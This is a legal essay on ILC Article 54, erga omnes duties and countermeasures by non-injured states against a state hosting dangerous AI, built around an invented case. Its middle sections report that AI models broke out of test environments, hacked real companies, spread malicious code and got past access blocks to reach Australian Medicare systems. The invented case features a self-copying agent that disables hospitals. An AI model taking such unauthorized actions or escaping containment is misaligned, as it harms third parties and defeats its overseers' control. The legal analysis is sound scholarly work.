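# Obligations owed to all states, ILC Article 54 and countermeasures by non-injured states against a host of dangerous AI

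## The legal question and the rules behind it

International law has no police force and, for many disputes, no court that can compel a state to appear. A wronged state may therefore pressure the wrongdoer directly, within limits, by withholding something it owes the wrongdoer, such as landing rights or access to money. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The rules for countermeasures by the victim are fairly settled. It is much less settled whether a state that has lost nothing may also take them on the ground that the broken duty protected everybody.

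AI gives this old dispute a new setting. A dangerous system may run in one country and do damage in others, while the host state (the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the system runs) leaves it running. Some states are harmed, and many more are unharmed but want to know whether they may do anything beyond complaining. Nearly all the usable law comes from disputes over sea mines, embassies, dams and airline routes, so any application to AI has to be argued by analogy.

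### What makes an act wrongful

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when international law treats conduct as the state's own, which is called attribution, and that conduct breaches an international obligation that binds the state at the time.

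Ministries, courts, police forces and town councils all act for the state. So do private people who act on the instructions of state organs or under their direction or control. Other private conduct does not count as the state's, even when a company is registered and pays taxes in the country. A state can still be responsible for its own failure to deal with what private people do. The International Law Commission gives the example of a crowd that seizes an embassy. The receiving state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible for failing to protect the building or to regain control of it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible, regardless of who had laid the mines in its waters, because it knew, or must have known, of them and warned nobody.

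The Commission also wrote that a state can act only through people, so every act of a state involves something a person did or failed to do. This seems awkward to apply to software that acts without instructions, but it causes little trouble where the complaint is about inaction, because the officials who left the system running are human and their inaction counts as the state's. The mines and the embassy are close analogies on this point, but looser ones on what the officials could have done, since a copied program, unlike a mine, does not stay in one place.

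Under Article 3, a host state cannot plead that its own law allowed the firm to operate. It also cannot plead that nobody in government meant any harm, unless the particular duty makes intention part of the breach. The particular duty also determines whether another state must have suffered damage before there is a breach.

### Duties, and the rules on what follows from a breach

The ILC Articles cover only what happens when a state breaches an international obligation. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on separating these secondary rules from primary rules, which set out what a state must do. A duty to supervise AI companies would be a primary rule, so a lawyer has to find it in a treaty or in customary law before turning to the Articles for the consequences of a breach. The main consequences are that the responsible state must stop the breach and repair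 the harm.

Articles 42 and 48 determine which states may insist on those consequences. An injured state is one whose own rights the breach has violated in one of the ways listed in Article 42. A non-injured state may still invoke responsibility under Article 48 if the duty is owed to all states or to a group of states it belongs to. A duty owed to the international community as a whole is called *erga omnes*, Latin for "toward all".

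The Articles are not a treaty, and states disagree about whether they should become one. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarizes the debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in October and November 2025. Supporters of a convention wanted legal certainty and safeguards against abuse. Opponents feared that negotiations would upset a careful balance, and some added that the Articles already largely reflect customary law. The Assembly left the question for 2028 in resolution 80/159 of 15 December 2025 (United Nations, *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*).

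Courts already refer to the Articles. The UN Secretary-General's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025), a compilation of decisions that do so, runs to 41 pages. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body gave the usual reasoning in 2002, when it called the Articles non-binding but held that Article 51, on proportionality, "sets out a recognized principle of customary international law".

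However, that authority has to be assessed article by article. In the 2025 debate, some delegations pointed out that courts cite certain provisions rarely or not at all. A lawyer cannot rely on the authority of Article 51 to support Article 54, which covers measures by non-injured states and in which the Commission deliberately left the main question open.

### Countermeasure, retorsion, sanction

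A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would otherwise breach a duty to the target state, but the law excuses it because it responds to that state's earlier wrong and aims to make that state comply. In the classic example, France refused to let Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal held in 1978 that France had breached the two countries' air services agreement and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate. The agreement remained in force throughout, since a countermeasure leaves the obligation in place and excuses non-performance only while the conditions for it hold.

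Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaches no international obligation, such as ending a voluntary aid programme or recalling an ambassador. It needs no legal justification, so a state can use it even when the other state has done nothing unlawful.

"Unilateral sanction" is a looser term for any restriction that a state imposes without a decision of the UN Security Council. A ban on another country's steel, for example, is retorsion if no treaty between the two countries promises access for steel. If a treaty does promise it, the same ban is a breach, and the government that imposed it has itself committed a wrong unless the ban falls under an exception in the treaty or qualifies as a valid countermeasure. A lawyer therefore needs to ask what, if anything, the measure breaches, whatever it is called.

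### The ordinary conditions

Articles 49 to 53 regulate countermeasures by an injured state. The chapter *Countermeasures*, which prints the Commission's text and commentary alongside later rulings, sets out the conditions in detail. In brief:

- **Article 49 (purpose):** the measure must target only the responsible state, aim only to make it stop and make reparation, and be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
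- **Article 50 (protected duties):** it may not involve force or impair fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, peremptory norms (rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide), diplomatic inviolability or an applicable dispute settlement procedure.
- **Article 51 (proportionality):** it must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question.
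- **Article 52 (procedure):** the state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though urgent steps to preserve its rights may come before the notice; it must hold off once the wrong has ceased and a court with binding powers has the case, unless the other side obstructs that process.
- **Article 53 (ending):** it must end as soon as the responsible state has complied.

A treaty can also tighten these rules or exclude countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, need its authorization before suspending trade concessions in response to a breach of its agreements.

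Even a state injured by a breach can get its response wrong. Hungary broke a treaty with Czechoslovakia by refusing to complete a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In 1997 the ICJ agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but rejected the diversion as disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

A state also acts at its own risk if it misjudges whether there was a wrong. In 2008, Mexico lost on a related point in a case brought by the American company Corn Products International. Mexico had imposed a tax that breached the North American Free Trade Agreement, and it defended the tax as a countermeasure against earlier breaches by the United States. The defence failed because the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the United States and so could not establish that those breaches had happened. It also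 failed because the tribunal found that the agreement gave investors rights of their own. A countermeasure may damage the interests of outsiders, but it does not excuse a breach of their rights. A government that grounds flights or freezes accounts should therefore check whether others hold treaty rights in them.

### How states make custom

Since the ILC Articles are not a treaty and leave the question open, a non-injured state that wants to take countermeasures must normally find permission in customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do. To establish a customary rule, the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require separate proof of a general practice and of its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*).

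Practice is general when it is widespread, representative and consistent. Not every state has to take part, and no minimum period applies, though the commentary in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) rules out "instant custom". Some inconsistency is tolerable, but the conduct must be comparable. Acts of retorsion, however many, are not evidence of a right to take countermeasures, because they are lawful without one.

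*Opinio juris* is a state's belief that the law requires or allows its conduct. Conduct that stems only from courtesy or political convenience does not count. For example, governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but not because they think the law requires it. The clearest evidence of *opinio juris* is a government's public statement that international law permits what it is doing. Silence from other governments can count as acceptance, but only if they knew of the practice, had time to respond and had reason to object.

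Suppose ten governments freeze a regime's assets after a massacre, breaching their treaties with it. If they cite only their values and security, they add to state practice but provide little evidence of *opinio juris*. If they say the law entitles them to suspend those treaties because the regime broke a duty owed to all states, they provide evidence of both. The case for such a right weakens if forty other governments protest that it does not exist.

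The Commission's own views, including a view that no rule exists, carry weight in this exercise. According to the United Nations commentary, how much weight they carry depends above all on how states have received the Commission's work.

### An invented case

The following facts are invented. A firm in host state H runs an AI agent system, software that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The system copies itself onto foreign servers and disables hospitals and ports in states A and B, at a cost of $2 billion. H received a warning 30 days earlier and did nothing. State T and eleven other states have lost nothing. T has an air services treaty with H and holds $500 million of H's central bank reserves.

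The firm is private, and nothing in these facts suggests that H directed it. Any claim against H therefore rests on what H's own officials failed to do after the warning. T's government wants to know whether it may suspend H's flights or freeze the reserves until H acts.

T's lawyer should first check whether the proposed step would breach any obligation T owes H. If it would not, the step is retorsion and T may take it. If it would, the lawyer must answer six questions in the following order.

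1. **Did H break a duty that bound it?** If no, there is no wrongful act, and not even A and B may take countermeasures. T is left with retorsion.
2. **Does H owe that duty to all states, or to a group that includes T?** If no, the dispute is between H and the states it injured. T has no legal claim of its own, unless it turns out to be one of them.
3. **Is T itself injured within the meaning of Article 42?** If no, T cannot rely directly on Articles 49 to 53 and needs another source for its right. A "yes" would bring T under the ordinary rules and take the lawyer straight to question 6.
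4. **Do the ILC Articles leave room for countermeasures by a non-injured state?** If no, T would have to argue against a text that courts widely follow, as well as prove its own right.
5. **Does custom permit them, on the evidence of what states have done and what they say the law is?** If no, T has no excuse. Suspending the flights in breach of the treaty would make T a wrongdoer too, and H could demand reparation from it.
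6. **Does the chosen measure meet the conditions on purpose, proportionality and procedure?** If no, that measure is unlawful even if T has the right in principle, and T must change it or choose another.

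## Identifying the duty the host state has broken

No general rule of international law forbids a state from hosting a dangerous AI system. States lawfully host chemical plants, nuclear reactors and virus laboratories, any of which could kill people across a border. T's lawyer therefore has to look for the breach in how H supervised the firm, or in what H did after the warning.

### Why the firm's acts are not the state's

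The tests for treating the attack on the hospitals as H's own act are strict, although that route would be simpler. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government. But the court did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. A government that gives an AI company a research grant or a cheap electricity contract has a much weaker tie to that company than the United States had to the contras.

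A government can adopt private conduct as its own. After students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. H would be in a similar position if its president praised the attacks and told the firm to carry on.

The state may also run the system itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorized actions. The Institute's use of the model is conduct of the United Kingdom. Pleading that no official approved the model's actions would not help much, since under Article 7 of the ILC Articles a state answers for its organs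 even when they exceed their instructions. The rule was written with disobedient officials in mind, so extending it to software is an analogy, but a fairly close one. A victim would still have to name an obligation that the actions breached.

### The Corfu Channel duty and cross-border harm

The mines in the Corfu Channel case damaged two British destroyers in October 1946. The ICJ ruled against Albania, relying on the rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. An arbitral tribunal had already reached a similar result for private industry in 1941, when it held Canada responsible for damage to crops and trees in Washington State caused by fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia.

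The ICJ restated the duty to prevent such damage in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. A state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. The standard is due diligence, so a state that took the measures reasonably open to it has met the duty even if the damage still occurs.

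The Corfu Channel duty covers any act contrary to another state's rights, but only if the host state knows about the act. The duty to prevent harm applies earlier, when a state licenses and inspects risky activities, but courts have developed it mainly in cases about smoke, damage to rivers and other environmental harm. H's case fits the Corfu Channel duty better because H had a warning.

Britain's main difficulty was proving that Albania knew of the mines. The Court refused to infer this merely from Albania's control of the waters, but it accepted circumstantial evidence because a victim can rarely investigate on another state's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. T has a dated warning, so it needs no such inference. Without one, T would struggle to prove knowledge, because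 an AI agent in a data centre, unlike a minelayer visible from the shore, looks from outside like any other program.

A state can also be at fault for failing to act on a risk it should have known about. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A government can therefore breach the duty by ignoring signs of the risk. It is harder to say how specific the risk must be. A speech about the dangers of AI gives H a reason to make inquiries, whereas a message naming the firm and the servers gives it a reason to act that day.

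The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities define risk to include a low probability of disaster, which supports applying them to rare but catastrophic AI failures. However, they cover only harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences". A lawyer can argue that when code stops a port crane, the stoppage is a physical consequence, but no international court has ruled on that argument.

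The law also takes account of what the state was able to do. When Uganda complained that the Congo had tolerated rebels near the two countries' border, the ICJ noted in 2005 that the rebels operated in remote mountains and refused to equate inaction with toleration. H may likewise have few cyber specialists, and it has no authority over the foreign servers to which the agent has already copied itself. But it can order the firm to shut down the original, demand the information needed to find the copies, and warn A and B.

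Giving a warning takes little effort. The ICJ found that the almost two hours between Albania's sighting of the British ships and the first explosion was enough time to alert them. H had 30 days to give a warning. An unenforced law would not excuse H either, because the pulp mills judgment requires vigilant enforcement and control over private as well as public operators.

Lawyers disagree about whether the breach occurs when a state fails to take care or only when harm results. Article 14 of the ILC Articles provides that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the ICJ took the same view of the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. On that reading, H could ignore ten warnings without breaching the duty if the agent crashed before it reached a hospital. On the other reading, due diligence is a duty of conduct, as the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion also describes it,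 so the failure to take care is itself the breach.

Some related duties clearly do not depend on harm. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along a river border without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road caused it significant harm. The disagreement does not matter to A and B, whose hospitals and ports have already gone down, but it matters a great deal to a state that wants to act before any damage occurs. That state should base its claim on a failure to assess the risk or to notify those exposed to it, though no court has yet required a state that hosts AI to do either.

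### The same duty in cyberspace

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have all stated that the duty applies to computer networks. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an unofficial restatement of the law by a group of experts, also applies it, but only when an operation affects a right of the victim state and has serious adverse consequences for that state. The territorial state must then do what is feasible to end the operation. Most of the experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks for future attacks, so T could not rely on the Manual to argue that H should have screened every AI company in advance.

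Other governments deny that the duty binds them in cyberspace. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and New Zealand said so, in varying terms, in 2020 and 2021. They had not seen enough state practice to support a binding rule, and the British government pointed out that UN expert reports list the duty among voluntary norms, which say what states "should" do. Supporters reply that a voluntary norm can exist beside a binding one and that the Corfu Channel judgment made no exception for any technology. The supporters have the better argument that a general duty exists, since a new tool does not normally need a new rule. Their case is weaker on details such as how much harm triggers the duty, because there is little state practice on cyber operations.

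T's lawyer should check what T has told the UN. If T has denied that the duty exists, H will quote the statement. H's denials matter less, because a state escapes an established customary rule only if it objected persistently while the rule was forming.

The Corfu Channel duty also covers only acts contrary to another state's rights, and governments disagree about which rights a hack infringes. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) sorts their positions on hacking by states into three groups. France and the African Union treat any unauthorized access as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western governments look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that a separate sovereignty rule has formed, and the United States has avoided a clear answer.

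For a private system, the test in the Tallinn Manual is whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out. Disabling a hospital causes a loss of functionality, so H's case satisfies both the French and the mainstream Western positions on sovereignty. Copying files from a system that continues to work may satisfy only the French position. Kurosaki points out that if a narrow view of sovereignty rules out a breach, the victim may have no basis for countermeasures and be left with retorsion or the contested plea of necessity, an emergency excuse for a state facing a grave and imminent peril.

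### What home states knew in 2026

Incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to establish the element of knowledge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. The company told its models they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the contractor Irregular, was online. The models broke into the systems of three real organizations, and one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines in about an hour.

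Anthropic found these cases on July 23 and 24, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. It also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

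One of Meta's models hacked another company, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the same contractor. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Meta's statement. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Google confirmed in September that its models had entered companies' systems during tests.

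On these facts, a claim that the United States knew of the Anthropic attacks would probably fail. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular was aware of the open connection until July, and officials could hardly have known of something the company had not noticed. Even when a company knows of a danger, its knowledge does not automatically count as the government's. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. To use those warnings against the United States, a claimant would have to show that a diligent government would have asked to see them.

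The general danger was foreseeable. Kurosaki notes that in June 2026 the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI would transform offensive cyber capabilities within "months, not years". The American government was also capable of asking for test results. A 2023 order required companies to share safety test results, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order he signed in June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation with industry to find software flaws, according to CGTN (2026). However, the old reporting rule may not have caught a faulty connection that the company itself had missed.

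The precautions Anthropic lists, checking every internet path before a test and monitoring the logs live, were ordinary, and a government could require both. In August 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations before a more consequential incident occurred. After July, the United States had notice that tests could go wrong in this way, so a repeat in 2027 would support a much stronger claim than the original incidents do.

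The claim would also need a victim abroad and enough harm. Anthropic's July report does not identify the victims' countries. Australia's case is clearer. According to the AI Incident Database, on June 18, 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service. It wrote files to an internal server, though officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a UN speech and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about its late disclosure.

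Under the African Union's strict view of sovereignty, the same intrusion would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out. But the intrusion seems to fall short of the serious consequences that the Tallinn Manual requires, and a claimant would still have to establish what American officials knew in June and where the agent was running. The host state may not be the company's home state, since an American firm may rent computers in a third country.

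### The right to life

Human rights law may impose a duty to regulate before any harm occurs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. Since the right binds states and not companies, the argument relies on a state's positive duty to protect people from threats to life, including those that private firms create.

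The threat need not come from a human being, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. The threat also need not be certain, because the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and accepts that a state may breach the duty even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm may be grave and irreversible. The duty also extends across borders, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. On this argument, a state that hosts AI developers would need laws on licensing, security and supervision.

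The precedents offer limited support. To show that a threat need not be imminent, Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. Druzin and colleagues also cite a European case about a Turkish rubbish tip that exploded in 1993, killing 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. That case is a good precedent against a state that ignored a specific warning, as H did, but not when scientists dispute whether the danger exists.

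The precautionary principle raises a similar difficulty. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading, on which the principle permits states to restrict a risky activity but does not require them to. That reading might help T defend a ban on H's AI products under trade law, but it would not show that H had broken a duty by leaving those products unregulated.

The argument is weakest in extending the duty to people in other countries. The Inter-American opinion is advisory and concerned the environment. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States holds that the Covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and under its jurisdiction, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. A claimant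 therefore has little treaty law to use against the two states where most of the leading AI companies are based. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, but it is much harder to prove that custom requires states to license software for the benefit of foreigners than that it forbids them to kill.

The case against H is easier than the extinction case, because shutting down hospitals is a known and immediate danger to patients. If H has accepted the Covenant, T's lawyer can plead the right to life alongside the Corfu Channel duty. The right to life should not be the only ground, because the patients are in A and B, outside H's territory.

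### Treaties and voluntary promises

A treaty that deals with the conduct directly avoids much of this argument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, requires each party to take any necessary measures to prevent anyone from developing such weapons on its territory. If H let a firm's AI system develop a biological weapon, the claim would rest on that text, and the novelty of AI would hardly matter. But the Convention does not cover ports or hospital computers.

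Treaties that deal more directly with these facts demand less of H. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime obliges its parties to criminalize intentional hacking and to help one another investigate, so H might breach it by refusing to preserve evidence for A. But it does not require a party to stop every attack, and if an AI agent acts without instructions, there may be no person who intended the intrusion.

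The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on AI risks, requires each party to assess whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Before relying on any of these treaties, the lawyer has to confirm that it is in force and that H has ratified it, not just signed it.

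Company promises do not fill the gap. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

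The Accord creates no duty between states because only one state signed it. The ICJ considered a comparable document in 1952, when Britain tried to sue Iran over an oil concession. The Court held that the concession was a contract between a government and a foreign company and gave Britain no treaty rights. A government can also bind itself by a public promise to the world, as France did in 1974 when it announced the end of its atmospheric nuclear tests, but only if it intends to be legally bound. Trump's description of the Accord suggests no such intention.

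The Accord may still be useful as evidence. According to Mascellino, it says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. After signing it, the American government could hardly argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable or that outside audits were impractical. But it could argue that the Accord was a reasonable precaution. That defence would be weaker if the companies ignored their promises and the government did nothing.

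### A danger is not yet a breach

| Duty | Elements | Proof needed | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel duty | Use of H's territory against another state's rights; knowledge; failure to act | A dated warning and steps H could have taken | Some governments deny that it applies in cyberspace |
| Preventing significant cross-border harm | Foreseeable risk; lack of due diligence; usually actual harm | What H's regulators required and enforced; cause and extent of the damage | The precedents mostly concern pollution |
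| Protecting the right to life | Foreseeable threat to life; inadequate protection; jurisdiction over the victims | H's treaty commitments; danger to particular people | Victims abroad |
| A specific treaty duty | A treaty in force for H that covers the conduct | Ratification, text and the act that breached it | Few treaties fit AI |

The ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows that a grave danger does not by itself create a legal prohibition. The Court acknowledged that these weapons could destroy all civilization, yet it found no comprehensive and universal ban on them in custom or in treaties, so it looked at the rules on particular uses. A claim against a state that hosts dangerous AI likewise needs to identify a specific obligation that the state has broken.

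Suppose T writes to H: "You are hosting a system that threatens humanity, and you must shut it down." H can reply that many technologies are dangerous, that its own experts disagree, and that T has cited no rule. T would have no answer, so it would have no excuse for suspending the flights.

A better letter would identify the firm and its servers, attach the dated warning, and record when the hospitals in A and B went offline. It would state that H breached the Corfu Channel duty by failing to disconnect the system or warn the two states during those 30 days. If H replies that its law gave no official the power to disconnect a private data centre, T can answer that Article 3 rules out that excuse and that the lack of such a power is evidence of poor diligence.

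## Deciding whether that duty is owed to all states

H can easily reply even to the better letter that the hospitals and ports are in A and B, so A and B may complain, but H owes T nothing. That reply fails only if H broke an obligation *erga omnes*, one that it owes to all states. The modern law on these obligations starts with two paragraphs of the ICJ's 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*.

### The Barcelona Traction case

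Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. Belgium lost because the right to bring a claim for harm to a Canadian company belonged to Canada.

The Court explained why Belgium needed a right of its own by distinguishing two kinds of duty in paragraph 33. A state owes some duties to one other state at a time, such as the duty to treat that state's investors properly. It owes others to the international community as a whole, and these are by their nature "the concern of all States". The Court added that, because the rights involved are so important, every state has a legal interest in protecting them. The Court's examples in paragraph 34 are the bans on aggression and genocide, and the rules on the basic rights of the human person,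 including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

Paragraphs 33 and 34 did not help Belgium, and the Court could have decided the case without them. They are also hard to reconcile with paragraph 91 of the same judgment, where the Court remarked that the universal human rights treaties did not entitle a state to protect victims regardless of their nationality. Later courts have relied on the two paragraphs so often that few lawyers now question them. Their reach is still unclear, because the Court gave examples but no method for adding to them.

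Lawyers have drawn two tests from the Court's practice: how important the protected right is, and whether the duty can be split into separate duties between pairs of states. An air services treaty among thirty countries can be split, since H can let T's airlines land while it turns Brazil's away. The ban on torture cannot be, because a government that tortures its own citizens wrongs no other state in particular. If the ban ran only between pairs of states, no state could ever enforce it. According to *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026), the Court first finds that states share an interest in compliance, and then relies on the importance of the right, the indivisible structure of the duty, or both.

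The importance of a duty does not by itself show that it is owed to all states. In the Tehran case, the ICJ said that no prerequisite for relations between states was more fundamental than the safety of envoys and embassies. Yet if a mob storms the Kenyan embassy, the claim ordinarily belongs to Kenya alone. H can make the same argument about hospitals.

### What courts have accepted so far

The decisions below come from several courts. *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, a 2025 proposal to the International Law Commission by its member Masahiko Asada, collects most of them.

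| Duty | Where a court accepted it |
|---|---|
| Not to commit aggression, genocide, slavery or racial discrimination | ICJ, 1970 |
| To respect a people's right to self-determination | ICJ, 1995, 2004, 2019 and 2024; European Court of Justice, 2016 |
| To observe certain rules of humanitarian law | ICJ, 2004 and 2024 |
| Not to acquire territory by force; to observe certain human rights rules | ICJ, 2024 |
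| Not to torture | Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, 1998 |
| To investigate torture suspects and prosecute or extradite them | ICJ, 2012, for parties to the Convention against Torture |
| To cooperate with the war crimes tribunals | Yugoslavia tribunal, 1997; Rwanda tribunal, 2010 |
| To protect human dignity | Special Court for Sierra Leone, 2004 |
| To prevent, investigate and punish the gravest international crimes | International Criminal Court, 2019 |
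| To preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed | Seabed Disputes Chamber, 2011 |
| To protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions | ICJ, 2025 |

Most of these duties forbid a state to do something terrible itself, whereas H only failed to act. That difference does not defeat T's argument. In the 2012 case, Senegal had not tortured anyone, but it was sheltering Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, and had failed to investigate the allegations promptly or send the case to its prosecutors. The ICJ held that Senegal owed both duties to every party to the Convention against Torture, including Belgium, which brought the case. A duty to supervise or investigate can therefore be owed to everyone if it protects a common concern, but T still has to show that containing an AI system qualifies as one.

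### The link with peremptory norms

The prohibitions of genocide, aggression, slavery and torture are also peremptory norms, and some lawyers treat peremptory norms and obligations *erga omnes* as one category. The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that peremptory norms give rise to obligations *erga omnes*, but the reverse does not always hold. If France and Germany signed a treaty permitting a slave trade between them, the treaty would be void, because the ban protects something they have no right to bargain away. Every other state therefore has an interest in their compliance with the ban, which makes the obligation *erga omnes*.

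Jurists disagree about whether the reverse is true, that is, whether every duty owed to all states comes from a peremptory norm. As Asada recounts, the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese held that it does, and that the two categories "inextricably coincide". Bruno Simma, later an ICJ judge, accepted in 1994 that they could differ in theory but found it hard to think of an example. Others hold that duties owed to all states are the larger category, which includes those from peremptory norms and others besides. The Commission took this view in its 2022 commentary, which gave certain rules on the common heritage of humankind as examples of non-peremptory duties owed to all states.

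The Commission's drafts show how closely obligations *erga omnes* are related to peremptory norms. Its 2000 draft articles attached special consequences to serious breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole, but the final 2001 text attached them to serious breaches of peremptory norms. In its commentary, the Commission describes only a "substantial overlap" between the two and a difference in emphasis, since peremptory norms concern the rank of a rule and obligations *erga omnes* concern who may insist on compliance with it.

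This matters to T because no list of peremptory norms includes a duty to supervise AI firms, so T's claim would fail here if Cassese was right. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion has made his view hard to defend, because the Court found duties owed to all states without relying on any peremptory norm.

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and became the first court to hold that the duty not to cause irreversible damage to the climate and the environment is itself peremptory. Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025) analyses this development. Three judges dissented, and the opinion is advisory and regional. If other courts adopted the holding, the duty would automatically be owed to all states, but it would cover only irreversible damage. Closing a port for a week would not qualify. An AI system that nobody could ever recall might come closer, although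 the judges were writing about ecosystems.

### The missing criteria

Asada's proposal centres on the lack of an agreed method for identifying obligations *erga omnes* that no court has yet named. Article 48 of the ILC Articles, the Commission's 2022 conclusions and the Barcelona Traction judgment all define the concept, but a reader cannot tell from those definitions which particular duties qualify. Asada warns that this uncertainty could destabilize international relations, because a breach may expose a state to lawsuits from any other state and perhaps to countermeasures.

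Asada would rather the Commission give criteria for identifying duties owed to all states than list them. If it listed only the duties that courts have named, readers might conclude that there are no others, and a longer list would include duties that states have not accepted. One method Asada suggests is to work out what the accepted examples have in common. Asada also raises the possibility that customary and treaty duties need different criteria.

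On 30 July 2026 the International Law Commission (2026) added the topic to its programme of work and appointed Asada as Special Rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports. Such projects usually take years, so T will have to argue its case without the Commission's finished work.

Both sides can use the gap. T can argue that the list is open, while H can argue that a state which wants to add to it must prove its case, and that clever drafting can make almost any rule appear to protect a common interest. Jackson and Paddeu quote two well-known scholars who raised this last concern. James Crawford, who steered the ILC Articles to completion, asked which international obligations do not in some sense protect a collective interest, and the Finnish scholar Martti Koskenniemi asked much the same about multilateral treaties. H's objection has force, because a test that covered every duty with a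 global benefit would cover most of international law.

### The seabed opinion of 2011

The closest analogy to T comes from the environmental rulings, the first of which concerned a state's supervision of a private company. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared it could not afford the costs if something went wrong. At Nauru's prompting, the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what obligations a sponsoring state has.

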